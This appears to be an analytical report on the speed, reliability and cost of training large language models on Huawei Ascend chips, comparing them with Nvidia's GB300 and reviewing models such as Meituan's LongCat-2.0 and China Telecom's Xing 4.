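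The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, but its network can't guarantee full speed between all chips at once. Huawei connects 64 Ascend 950DTs in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches to reach 8,192. Epoch AI explains that the advertised 1 TB/s is the speed at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip must pass through shared links, which may be congested.

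If the links out of each pod could carry only a quarter of the data that its chips can send, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s when all of them sent data to other pods at once, less than on CloudMatrix. Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate the real speed. Software can reduce the problem by keeping tensor and expert traffic among neighboring chips, so that mainly gradients cross between pods. A lab would need such software anyway for a cluster of 50,000 chips, which would take about 49 of the 1,024-chip systems that Huawei currently lists.

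### Measured results on Ascend

Huawei's Pangu team simulated about 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the Ascend 910B. It chose a design with wide layers because the chip has high arithmetic speed relative to its memory and links. In the first setup, 4,000 chips processed 610,000 tokens per second with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 18.9 percent. The final setup processed 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,000 chips, with an MFU of 30.0 percent.

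Larger clusters usually have a lower MFU, so the extra chips are unlikely to explain the improvement. *Pangu Ultra MoE* attributes it to four sets of software changes. The MFU values below come from applying the paper's relative gains to the starting MFU.

| Change | How it saved time | MFU afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recalculation and swapping | Chips recalculated only certain intermediate results, or moved them to the server's memory, instead of recalculating whole layers | 21.9% |
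| Overlapping | Chips worked on one microbatch while data for another was in transit | 24.3% |
| Faster instructions | The servers' ordinary processors kept the Ascends supplied with work and paused less often to synchronize | 28.2% |
| Fused operations | Single programs replaced groups of small ones | 30.0% |

The largest gain came from fixing a delay in the servers' CPUs, which had been too slow in sending instructions to the Ascend chips. The network was only one of several causes of lost time.

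The 30 percent figure needs care when someone uses it to estimate training time. With 39 billion active parameters, the formula of six operations per parameter and token gives:

6 × (39 × 10^9) × (1.46 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 0.32 PFLOPS each, 6,000 910Bs have a combined peak of 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so by this count the MFU was about 18 percent. The Pangu team probably also counted arithmetic that the formula leaves out, such as the comparisons between tokens in the model's attention layers. Combining the simple formula with a 30 percent MFU may therefore overestimate the speed of an Ascend run. Fan and colleagues avoid a similar problem by comparing tokens per second when two software packages count operations differently.

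*SLAI T-Rex* reports a larger improvement on newer hardware. The team adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and updated all of its parameters on CloudMatrix 384. An open-source recipe gave an MFU of 11.67 percent, which the team raised to 34.22 percent. To find the bottlenecks, it measured how long the chips spent on each type of operation:

| Type of work | Share of measured time |
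|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |
| Calculation | 47.8% |

Expert traffic took little time, which supports Huawei's decision to build a large, fast network. Much of the pipeline time went to waiting for other stages. Removing all communication would at most have about doubled the speed (1 ÷ 0.478 ≈ 2.1). The team nearly tripled it, so part of the gain must have come from faster calculation.

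To reduce communication, the team split the matrices in the attention layers two ways instead of four and kept each expert whole. It also moved some of the training data that the chips needed only once per step to the servers' memory. The freed space allowed larger microbatches and less recalculation. An AI agent then helped rewrite slow programs.

This is good evidence of how efficiently Ascends can train a very large model, but weaker evidence of how reliably they can do it. The team's long stability test ran for 800 steps on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash without a failed step. It used 128 "NPUs" in eight servers, which must mean 128 dies, or 64 complete 910Cs. Meituan has not published an MFU for its much larger LongCat-2.0 run.

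Nvidia's recent results look worse than Ascend's by MFU but much better by speed. Fan and colleagues publish speeds, so the Nvidia MFU percentages below assume the GB300's rated 5 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. The Ascend speeds assume the chips' 16-bit ratings.

| Run | Parameters (active) | Chips | MFU | Useful PFLOPS per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion (39 billion) | 6,000 Ascend 910Bs | 30% | 0.10 |
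| SLAI T-Rex | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 | 34% | 0.27 |
| Nvidia, internal model | 2 trillion (130 billion) | 12,288 GB300s | 21% | 1.06 |
| Nvidia, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about half its layers | – | 256 GB300s | 19% | 0.94 |

A GB300 did three and a half to four times as much useful arithmetic as a 910C, even though it used a smaller share of its peak. Faster arithmetic units are harder to keep busy, because memory and links don't speed up as much. The test on the shortened DeepSeek model was also easier than real training, because Nvidia forced the router to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which was not done in the run on 12,288 chips.

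### CANN, Huawei's software

Developers program Ascends through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind CUDA. *SLAI T-Rex* shows that the weakness lies mainly in newer operations. Standard matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix circuits busy 85 to 95 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, in which each token refers to only a selected part of the text. Calculating the gradients for sparse attention took about 17 percent of the computing time, more than any other operation, but the arithmetic circuits were active for less than a tenth of that time. The chips spent most of that time locating and moving data.

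A single training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, most of which ran for less than 20 microseconds. Each one has to be started and usually has to read and write memory. The team made one common operation almost nine times as fast by combining its pieces into a single program. A large community of outside developers has already published many such improvements for Nvidia chips, but a new type of model can run badly on Ascends until someone writes the missing programs.

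Poor software can also stop a project. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since made the software for the 950PR more compatible with CUDA, and Wccftech relays a Reuters report that Chinese technology companies now plan to use the chip more widely. Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive as Chinese labs find its faults and help Huawei fix them. An embargo would speed this up by leaving the labs with fewer alternatives.

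### What failures cost

When a chip fails in the middle of a run, the cluster usually has to stop, replace the faulty machine and reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. If failures are independent, the average time between them is:

time between failures = average life of one chip ÷ number of chips

Huawei has reported cutting daily training failures by 70 percent, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that it didn't say how many failures it started with. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the servers and cables, stops the training run once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then stop every five hours, and one of 50,000 chips every hour.

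Saving a checkpoint takes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the losses are:

| | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 50,000 chips, 70% fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 5 hours | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
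| Time between checkpoints | 24 minutes | 11 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Time lost to repeated work | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Time lost to restarting | 3% | 17% | 5% |
| Productive time | 89% | 65% | 85% |

About 50,000 Ascend 950DTs match the rated 8-bit speed of 10,000 GB300s. If both chips were equally reliable, the Ascend cluster would stop five times as often and lose about three times as much of its time. Its extra switches and optical links could increase the difference.

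Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a large Ascend cluster would be productive 40 to 75 percent of the time, a range that includes the example's 65 percent. Productive time depends most on how long restarts take. If a restart took 25 minutes instead of ten, the 50,000-chip cluster would be productive only about 40 percent of the time. A lab can shorten restarts by keeping spare servers ready.

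Saving a checkpoint in one minute would also require fast storage. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would have a checkpoint of about 34 TB. Each of the 50,000 chips would save less than 1 GB, but the storage system would have to write more than 500 GB per second.

### Whether one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends

The ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 applies only to training. For inference (running a finished model), Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put it at three to five, partly because inference depends more on memory speed. A lab can also run many separate copies of a model, so a failed chip stops only one copy.

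Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's inference figures compare measured Nvidia performance with modeled Huawei performance. In a public test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed the equivalent of 79 billion tokens per day, or about 1.1 billion per chip. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion per day, or 0.19 to 0.30 billion per chip. Each GB300 therefore processed about four to six times as many tokens, slightly above the ratio they give, but the test used settings that favored Nvidia. Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow also found that CloudMatrix 384 outperformed Nvidia's older H800 when running DeepSeek's R1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*.

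The training ratio is easier to test against measurements. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect 50,000 GB300s to finish the K3-scale run in about five days, compared with 49 days for the same number of Ascend 950DTs. Dividing the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the chips and the time gives:

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (50,000 × 5 days) ≈ 1.1 PFLOPS per GB300

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (50,000 × 49 days) ≈ 0.11 PFLOPS per 950DT

The GB300 figure is close to the 1.06 PFLOPS that Fan and colleagues measured on 12,288 chips, although it seems to include almost no time lost to failures. The 950DT figure is only 11 percent of the chip's 8-bit rating. It matches an MFU of 30 percent in 16-bit arithmetic, in a cluster that is productive about 69 percent of the time. The estimate therefore seems to include little or no speedup from training in 8 bits on the 950DT.

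If the 950DT reached 30 percent of its 8-bit rating with the same productive time, it would deliver 0.21 PFLOPS, and one GB300 would equal about five of them. Thirty percent is probably too favorable to Huawei, since Nvidia's chips reached only about 20 percent of their 8-bit rating. At 20 percent, the ratio would be almost eight to one. A reasonable estimate is therefore eight to ten 950DTs per GB300 for a lab that trains in 16 bits or has immature software, and five to eight for a lab that makes good use of 8-bit arithmetic. At five to one, a 950DT cluster would use about four times as much electricity as a GB300 cluster for the same run, instead of six to seven times.

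## Models trained on Chinese accelerators so far

The largest known training run on Chinese accelerators took about 10^25 FLOP. The delivery company Meituan used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat-2.0, a language model it released on June 30, 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

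Other claims about models "trained on Ascend" need checking, because they may cover only some stages of training. Pre-training takes the most computing power. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A lab can post-train and run a model on Ascends while still depending on Nvidia for pre-training.

Until recently, almost every Chinese lab depended on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024. On June 17, 2026, 13 days before LongCat-2.0 came out, Shen (2026) still knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon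 replace Nvidia?*).

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training text. According to the card, Meituan did all the training on superpods of specialized AI chips. The usual formula gives:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Meituan announced that the cluster steadily processes more than 1 trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At 1 trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take five weeks. That agrees with the duration of more than a month given in Meituan's technical blog, as summarized in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026).

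Meituan reports that the model's error never jumped so badly that it had to roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint, though chips and links failed during the work. The announcement credits automatic recovery and better handling of communication errors with cutting the average daily failure rate by more than 70 percent, but gives no starting rate. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the same percentage to Huawei. Meituan's engineers also wrote programs that give exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation, so that a faulty chip would stand out.

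Several features of the model save arithmetic or memory traffic. Some of its experts return the token unchanged. The router picks more of these for easy tokens, so the number of active parameters can range from 33 billion for an easy token to 56 billion for a hard one. Another 135 billion parameters are in a table of short token sequences, which the model looks up instead of calculating. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that Meituan found almost no benefit from using that many parameters for more experts. The attention layers read memory in continuous blocks, which is faster than fetching scattered pieces.

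### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. The maker is probably Huawei, because the announcement mentions HCCL, the software library that Huawei's Ascend chips use to exchange data.

Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* (2026) puts the memory of Meituan's chips at about 60 GB. The Ascend 910B, with 64 GB, fits Meituan's description. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rule out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and the 950 series, for which they give 112 to 144 GB. Even the 96 GB version of the 950DT has more memory than the H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that Meituan used 910Bs or a comparable domestic chip.

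However, Meituan may have counted each of the 910C's two 64 GB dies as a separate device, as the *SLAI T-Rex* team did. According to XYZ Labs, outside developers think Meituan used 910Cs because of the 64 GB per die and the speed of the network cards. The cluster's layout also fits that view, since Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs.

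Speed gives another way to compare the possibilities. At 1 trillion tokens a day, each of 50,000 accelerators would do:

(10^12 × 6 × 48 × 10^9) ÷ (86,400 seconds × 50,000) ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second

That is 0.067 PFLOPS, which implies a different MFU for each reading of "50,000 accelerators":

| What Meituan counted | Memory each | Rated 16-bit speed each | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Bs | 64 GB | 0.32 PFLOPS | 21% |
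| 50,000 dies in 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | 64 GB | 0.39 PFLOPS | 17% |
| 50,000 complete Ascend 910Cs | 128 GB | 0.78 PFLOPS | 9% |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run reached an MFU of about 18 percent by the same formula, so either of the first two readings is plausible. XYZ Labs gives an MFU of over 30 percent for LongCat-2.0. That figure may include arithmetic that the formula leaves out, as Huawei's own figure for Pangu probably did. The LongCat-2.0 cluster was therefore probably equivalent to 16,000 to 20,000 H100s. Fifty thousand complete 910Cs would have been equivalent to about 40,000 H100s.

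Who made the dies matters more to an outside state. Fifty thousand would be about 2 percent of the more than two million dies that TSMC made for Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) had already described CloudMatrix as a computer of mostly Chinese-designed chips, "most likely fabricated abroad". The silicon in the chips that Trivium China described as "Chinese-made" may therefore have been made outside China.

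Meituan has also not published the exact length of the run, the number of failures, or the time it lost to saving checkpoints and restarting. Without these figures, other developers cannot tell how much longer a larger run on the same chips would take.

### How strong the LongCat models are

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2. According to Tabbit's summary of the results, LongCat-2.0 did worse than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at finding information on the web, answering graduate-level science questions and following instructions.

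Outside tests were less favorable, placing LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and below the leading models, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Meituan also pointed to the popularity of a preview version, which became one of the three most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter. XYZ Labs considers this better evidence than test scores because developers chose the model without knowing who had made it. But the preview was free, according to Tabbit, so price could explain much of the demand.

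Meituan released a successor, LongCat-2.5, on November 2. It has the same number of parameters but can also understand images. 秦 (2026) reports in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* that Meituan again used only domestic chips, and that one stage of training covered several trillion tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens. If Meituan started from the parameters of LongCat-2.0, each extra trillion tokens would have added only about 3 percent to the original 10^25 FLOP.

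Meituan places LongCat-2.5 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several common tests. Anthropic released those models in May and July, according to Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026), so by this measure LongCat-2.5 was three to six months behind them. This estimate depends on which tests Meituan chose. 凤凰网's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that LongCat-2.5 beat Opus 5 on LongCatClawBench, which appears to be Meituan's own test. It scored lower than Opus 5 on Terminal Bench, which measures how well a model uses a computer's command line.

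### China Telecom's Xing 4

China Telecom has been more open about its hardware. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. In late November, China Telecom streamed live data from the training system for three days, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. China Telecom released the model as Xing4.1-Preview in early December.

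The team made the model wider and shallower than usual to suit the 910C. The chip's matrix circuits are strong, but its memory and its circuits for other arithmetic are weaker. Each layer adds some non-matrix work, such as rescaling numbers and choosing experts. Using fewer, wider layers reduces this overhead and gives the matrix circuits larger multiplications to do.

| | Layers | Width of each expert | Experts used per token |
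|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper design | 60 | 1,536 | 6 |
| Chosen design | 45 | 2,048 | 8 |

Both designs have 256 experts per layer and the same product of layer count and expert width, 92,160. The experts in the chosen design can therefore store about as much knowledge as those in the other design, and the chosen design trained about 10 percent faster.

The team then changed how it divided the work. In tests on 1,024 neural processing units (NPUs), it had first used a pipeline with four stages and eight microbatches, which leaves the chips idle about 27 percent of the time.

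It removed the pipeline by splitting each copy of the model across the chips of one superpod. The chips gather each layer's parameters shortly before they need them and discard the gathered parameters afterward. This requires a lot of communication, but nearly all of it stays on the fast links inside the superpod, and the traffic between superpods is mainly gradients.

| Setup | Time per training step |
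|---|---|
| Four-stage pipeline | 36.4 s |
| No pipeline | 31.8 s |
| No pipeline, with one chip updating each matrix | 28.9 s |
| Same, with selective recalculation | 26.9 s |
| Same as the 28.9 s setup, with earlier gradients for the attention selector | 24.5 s |

The change in the third row removes duplicated work. Xing 4's method for updating its parameters needs a whole matrix at once, and every chip that held part of a matrix had been repeating the same calculation. In the new version, one chip does the calculation and sends the others their parts. The attention selector in the last row selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Calculating its gradients layer by layer frees memory sooner.

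The fastest setup processed about 49 percent more text per second than the pipeline. All these tests used sequences of 262,144 tokens, so the gains might differ in ordinary pre-training on shorter texts. In one layer's forward pass, the programs that run and train the selector took 52 percent of the measured time. Chi and Xu report a gain of 15 to 30 percent for the complete training system.

Xing 4 probably took much less compute to train than LongCat-2.0. It has 17 billion active parameters, so training it on a trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, and China Telecom would have needed nearly 100 trillion tokens to match Meituan's total. *TeleChat to Xing4* has no section on test results, so it is better evidence about Ascend clusters than about the model. The lab is now training a version with a trillion parameters.

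### Models from Huawei, Z.ai and ByteDance

Huawei trains its Pangu models on its Ascend chips and publishes them as openPangu. The best-documented case is Pangu Ultra MoE. Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer, so their results are a weaker guide to what other labs could achieve.

The Chinese lab Z.ai used Ascend chips to train GLM-Image, an image generator. Shen lists it among five models trained at least partly on local chips. Training an image generator usually takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, so GLM-Image adds little to the evidence from Meituan.

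Some people have also claimed that Z.ai trained GLM-5, its much larger language model, on Ascends, but the evidence they cite does not support this. In a forum discussion, erwald and cherryteastain disagreed about a company statement that Z.ai had developed its latest model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The user cherryteastain took this to mean that chips designed for inference had been used for training, but the plainer reading is that Z.ai used them to run the model.

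Chi and Xu report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. They don't name the chip or give the size of the cluster, but they describe the work as preparation for larger runs.

### DeepSeek's use of Ascend

After the failed R2 run on Ascends, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It released a preview of its next major model, V4, on April 24, 2026, and described it as optimized for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. According to a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated that this many could run DeepSeek's models for its customers and do much of its post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek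 had used them to pre-train V4.

Press accounts disagree about whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips to run V4-Pro, the larger version, but not to train it. Machine Heart claims that DeepSeek trained and ran V4 entirely on Chinese accelerators. One reason to doubt this claim is that Machine Heart also dates the preview two months too late. Another is Shen's finding in June that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

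A separate project may have added to the confusion. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that researchers from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions announced in June that they had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They started from DeepSeek's finished model. *SLAI T-Rex* appears to describe this work.

DeepSeek may now try pre-training on Ascends again. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report by STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that cites several industry sources. Bloomberg reported earlier that DeepSeek had no plan to train on the 950DTs it wants for running models. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek has since changed its plans or intends to train V5 on a different cluster.

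A DeepSeek V5 trained on Ascend 950s would be stronger evidence than LongCat-2.0 of what China could do under an embargo, because those chips cannot use stockpiled TSMC dies. So far, DeepSeek's clearest success with Ascends is in running models. On December 1, it published the software it uses to serve customers on Ascends.

### Labs that still rely on Nvidia

Meituan can tolerate being a few months behind. Its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors in August that its models would support its main business and that it would not become a "token factory", as 秦 reports. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete on model quality, and both still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

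US limits on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. This suggests that Moonshot depends on that access and does not expect Ascends to replace the lost computing power quickly, though it does expect to keep releasing models.

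Other labs are also short of computing power. In December, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese lab MiniMax, rated the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint on building it. An Ascend cluster large enough to train a leading model would use chips that customers want for running models.

### How far the largest run lies below the frontier

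Training LongCat-2.0 took 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the old US marker for frontier training and less than half of what Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for one of the largest American runs, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 50 times as much as LongCat-2.0, although the Grok estimate includes reinforcement learning and the LongCat one does not. Newer American models may have used more.

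By compute alone, LongCat-2.0 belongs with much older models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as Meituan used more than three years later. Yet LongCat-2.0 competes with models from 2026 on some tests. Better algorithms could account for much of the difference. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a run in June 2026 would be worth about 35 times as much as one of the same size in March 2023:

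3^3.25 ≈ 35

American labs benefit from better algorithms too, and apply them to much larger training runs. That helps explain why LongCat-2.0 can match leading models in some coding tests while trailing them in science questions and web research.

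## What a frontier-scale run on Ascend would take and cost

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about eight and a half months on 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. The cluster would probably cost around $8 billion, four to five times as much as Nvidia hardware that could do the same work in the same time. Supply might be a bigger obstacle than cost, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026.

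### How large frontier runs are now

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, but xAI released it 17 months ago. Epoch AI also finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, they would now take:

5 × 10^26 × 5^(17/12) ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That extrapolation may be too high, because no published estimate confirms a run of that size. A more cautious estimate starts from the largest AI data center in June 2025, which had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At an MFU of 30 percent in 16-bit arithmetic, it could have done about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in four months. A run of 10^27 FLOP is therefore plausible for a model released in 2026.

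Passing the old US marker of 10^26 FLOP no longer puts a model at the frontier. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027. The calculations below use 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the main target because it is the largest figure supported by a published estimate.

### How long the run would take

The length of a run depends on how much arithmetic the cluster completes each second:

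time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × MFU × productive share of time)

Suppose that a lab has 200,000 950DTs and trains in 16-bit arithmetic, at 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. That is roughly the speed of the chips in Huawei's cabinets. If the MFU is 30 percent, as in Huawei's Pangu run, and the cluster is productive 75 percent of the time, it completes:

200,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 2.25 × 10^19 FLOP per second

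A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 257 days.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's peak speed, but it halves the training time only if the MFU stays at 30 percent. Nvidia's chips reached only about 20 percent of their 8-bit peak in published tests. At 20 percent, the run would take 193 days, and at 15 percent, 8-bit training would save no time.

| Size of run | 16-bit, 30% MFU | 8-bit, 20% MFU | 8-bit, 30% MFU |
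|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 51 days | 39 days | 26 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 257 days | 193 days | 129 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 514 days | 386 days | 257 days |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.5 years |

The weakest assumption is the share of time the cluster is productive. In the earlier example, each chip stopped the run once every 50,000 hours, and a cluster of 50,000 chips was productive 65 percent of the time. With 200,000 of those chips, the run would stop every 15 minutes and take ten minutes to restart, so it would make almost no progress. To be productive 75 percent of the time, the cluster could stop no more than about once every 100 minutes, which would require each chip to be six to seven times as reliable. Software that let the rest of the cluster continue without the failed machines would also help. Nobody has published a run on close to 200,000 Ascends, so it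 is unclear whether Huawei's systems can reach 75 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because a developer can finish sooner by waiting for better chips and algorithms. The 257-day run is just under that limit, but the 514-day run exceeds it. If the lab could get the same number of chips at twice the speed by waiting six months, it would finish the larger run in about 440 days, including the wait.

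American developers can finish such runs much faster. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center, has about 14 times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. That is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. With the same MFU and productive share, Colossus 2 would complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 23 days.

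### A smaller run the size of Kimi K3's

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days (with a range of 33 to 146) to complete a smaller run, the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP they attribute to Kimi K3. About 27,000 chips could do it in 90 days, and about 81,000 in 30.

Those figures all come to about 2.4 million chip-days, so they are accurate only if a cluster three times as large works three times as fast. In practice, the larger cluster would lose more time to failures.

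The wide range comes from the formula's two factors, MFU and the share of time spent on productive training. To finish in 33 days, the cluster would have to turn 34 percent of its 16-bit peak into useful work after all losses, while a 146-day run would require only 8 percent. If those extremes correspond to the 75 and 40 percent productive time that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume, MFU would be about 45 percent for the shorter run and 19 percent for the longer one.

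Scaling their estimate up to Grok 4's size and 200,000 chips gives 255 days, close to the 257 days above. This only checks the arithmetic, because both calculations rely on Huawei's reported MFU of 30 percent. Their range is more informative, running from about 170 days to more than two years when scaled the same way.

It also leaves out the uncertainty about how much text K3 was trained on. If Moonshot used twice the assumed 35 trillion tokens, every estimate of the training time would double.

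### What the cluster would cost

Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs $20,000, so 200,000 of them would cost $4 billion. The price is uncertain because Huawei has not published one. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At that price, the cluster's chips would cost $3.2 billion.

The lab also needs servers, network equipment, buildings and cooling. For the largest models, about half of the spending on training goes to AI chips and the rest to other hardware and energy, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If the same split held for Ascend chips, the whole cluster would cost about $8 billion. It could cost more because Huawei's systems use more network equipment for each unit of computing power.

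Estimates for a real site give a higher figure. Huawei is adding a building at Horinger that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects will hold about 76,000 950DTs when it opens in 2028. The building would add $5.1 billion to the cost of the campus and 135 megawatts to its power capacity, or $67,000 and 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would cost $13.4 billion.

Epoch AI's cost estimate for the Horinger campus is probably too high. It comes to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, which suggests that Epoch AI multiplied power capacity by a standard rate instead of adding up Huawei's prices. At that rate, a GB300 drawing 2.1 kW would cost about $80,000 including its share of the building, twice the price of the chip alone. The rate therefore seems to fit Nvidia's systems, whose chips cost more per kilowatt than Huawei's.

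| Basis | Cost per 950DT | Cost of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, at DeepSeek's reported price | $16,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Chips only, at Epoch AI's assumed price | $20,000 | $4.0 billion |
| Chips as half of the total | $40,000 | $8.0 billion |
| Epoch AI's rate per megawatt | $67,000 | $13.4 billion |

Electricity would add little to the cost. At 1.8 kW per chip, the cluster would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours in 257 days. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some parts of China in 2025. At that price, the electricity would cost about $125 million before cooling, compared with about $180 million at the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier.

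The lab would still own the cluster after the run. If the equipment lasts four years, a 257-day run would use up about 18 percent of its life, or $1.4 billion of the $8 billion. Developers usually quote the cost of a model this way. A state that could not rent the chips from anyone would need the full $8 billion up front.

### The cost multiple

The cost multiple compares that spending with the cost of the same run on leading-edge chips. For the chips alone, it is:

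cost multiple = Ascends needed per GB300 × (price of an Ascend ÷ price of a GB300)

Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. The GB300 may cost somewhat more, but $40,000 is a reasonable round figure. If an Ascend costs half as much as a GB300, and one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends, then Ascend chips cost four to five times as much for the same work.

The result is similar for the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. It would take 51 million chip-days on Ascends and about 5.5 million on GB300s, at the 1.06 PFLOPS per chip that Nvidia's engineers measured on 12,288 GB300s. If each complete system costs twice as much as its chip and lasts four years, the run would cost $1.4 billion on Ascends and $300 million on GB300s, or 4.7 times as much on Ascends. This comparison slightly favors Nvidia because the GB300 figure excludes time lost to failures.

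Different assumptions about price and performance can roughly halve or double the multiple:

| Assumption | Ascends per GB300 | Price of a 950DT | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8–10 | $20,000 | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek's reported price | 8–10 | $16,000 | 3.2–4 |
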